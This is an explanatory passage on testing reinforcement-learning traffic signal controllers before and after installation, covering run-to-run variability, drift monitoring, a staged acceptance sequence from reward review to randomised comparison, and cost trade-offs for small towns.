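Standard reliability figures describe a finished device. Reinforcement learning adds uncertainty because training starts from random settings and explores at random, so the same program can produce a good policy one day and a bad one the next. Suppose ten training runs give these average delays, in seconds:

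20, 20, 21, 21, 21, 22, 22, 23, 24, 140.

The average of the worst fifth of the runs, called the conditional value at risk, is 82 seconds and shows the failure. Neither the mean of 33.4 seconds nor the median of 21.5 describes this risk well, and the middle half of the runs, which lies between 21 and 23 seconds, suggests a very consistent method. The signals in the Ingolstadt simulation had the same pattern.

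A few successful runs are weak evidence of reliability. If all ten runs had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With five runs, the upper limit is 45 percent.

However, a city installs only one policy and can reject bad ones before installation. Spread between training runs matters most when engineers have to retrain, for example after a new lane opens. For the installed policy, the relevant spread is across days, weather conditions and groups of road users. The same measures apply, such as the average of the longest 5 percent of waits on each movement. Rare conditions also need long tests. Researchers have to simulate 10,000 hours to observe about ten examples of something that happens in one hour out of a thousand.

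Performance can drift after installation, as it does with fixed plans. If average weekday delay is normally 30 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, a rise to 33 seconds is hard to notice on any one day. The average over 20 weekdays has a standard deviation of about 0.45 seconds if the days are independent, so the same rise is obvious. Engineers can also monitor the inputs, since a detector that counts twice its usual traffic may be faulty long before anyone notices longer queues.

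A policy that keeps learning can get worse because of its own updates, and its final performance may not show this. If weekly delays are 30, 28, 27, 45 and 29 seconds, the last figure looks fine, but drivers had 45-second delays in the fourth week. The largest rise above the best previous result, here 18 seconds, measures this decline. Freezing the policy between approved updates avoids the problem and makes earlier test results easier to rely on.

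### An acceptance sequence

Each kind of test detects different faults, and those that need the fewest resources should come first. The sequence below, for a learned signal controller, combines methods from the studies and the Interstate 24 project with ordinary engineering practice. No authority has adopted it in this form.

| Stage | What the agency does | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward review | Calculates totals for good and bad outcomes before training | A reward that favours blocking a street |
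| Simulation | Trains several times; varies junctions, demand, faults and simulator | Unreliable training, narrow competence |
| Bench test | Connects the policy to a real controller and conflict monitor | Missing rules, late or lost messages |
| Open-loop test | Feeds in live detector data and only records the decisions | Sensor problems, odd choices in real traffic |
| Supervised pilot | Runs one junction at set hours with staff ready to intervene | Effects on real drivers and pedestrians |
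| Randomised comparison | Switches between old and new control by day | The actual change in delay |
| Monitoring | Tracks each movement and repeats tests after updates | Drift, worn detectors, rare failures |

In bench tests, testers should replace the policy with a program that requests forbidden changes. Eight permitted pairs of movements give 56 possible changes from one pair to another. Trying each one at every second of a 60-second green takes 3,360 tests, or about 28 hours in real time. If the controller passes, it will block those changes from any policy, including versions not yet trained.

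The open-loop test shows how often the policy's actions would have differed from the existing controller's, and engineers can review the largest differences by hand. Before the pilot begins, the agency should write down the conditions that will end it, such as any pedestrian waiting more than two minutes, because people who have spent a year on a project can easily explain away a bad week.

The randomised comparison must run longer if the expected gain is smaller. If average delay varies by 4 seconds from day to day, detecting a 5-second improvement takes about 10 days under each controller, assuming the usual 80 percent chance of detection and 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a 2-second improvement takes about 63 days under each, or roughly six months of weekdays in total.

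Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a new signal controller has made junctions safer. At junctions with five crashes a year each, detecting a 20 percent reduction would take about 140 junction-years of data, or about 17 months at 100 junctions. Agencies therefore have to rely on more frequent warning signs, such as hard braking and drivers running red lights, although fewer of these may not mean proportionately fewer crashes.

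A forecaster for bus planners needs much less testing than a crowd counter that triggers evacuations. Testing the forecaster on past records, comparing it with a simple baseline, watching for drift and checking whether planners make better decisions would address most of the risk. The crowd counter needs tests of the whole process, including drills in which staff receive an alarm and have to reach the gate.

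### Cost and delayed benefits

Supporters of learned control can object that this testing delays a real benefit. At a junction with 2,000 vehicles an hour for 12 hours a day, a policy that saves 5 seconds per vehicle would save drivers 33 hours a day in total. The randomised comparison avoids half of the loss from waiting, because the new controller runs on half the days. A policy that adds 5 seconds per vehicle would waste the same 33 hours a day, and an agency that skips the comparison might never find out whether its controller reduces or increases delay.

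Cost is a more serious problem for small towns. At many junctions, completing all seven stages would cost more than the time saved is worth. But towns can share much of the work. One bench test covers a model of controller with a given set of rules, and a state could run the simulations for each common type of junction and publish the results. Each town would then need to check only its own sensors, minimum greens and traffic. If even those checks would cost more than the likely gain, the town would do better to retime its existing signals.

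Learned policies need stricter requirements than fixed timing plans because an engineer can read a fixed plan in full and see the longest red it will ever produce, while a learned policy has such a limit only if someone has programmed it into the guard. Critics also complain that nobody asks this much of ordinary plans, which engineers sometimes leave unchanged for years. That is a fair criticism of how agencies maintain signals, and comparing old and new control by day would be useful for conventional plans too.
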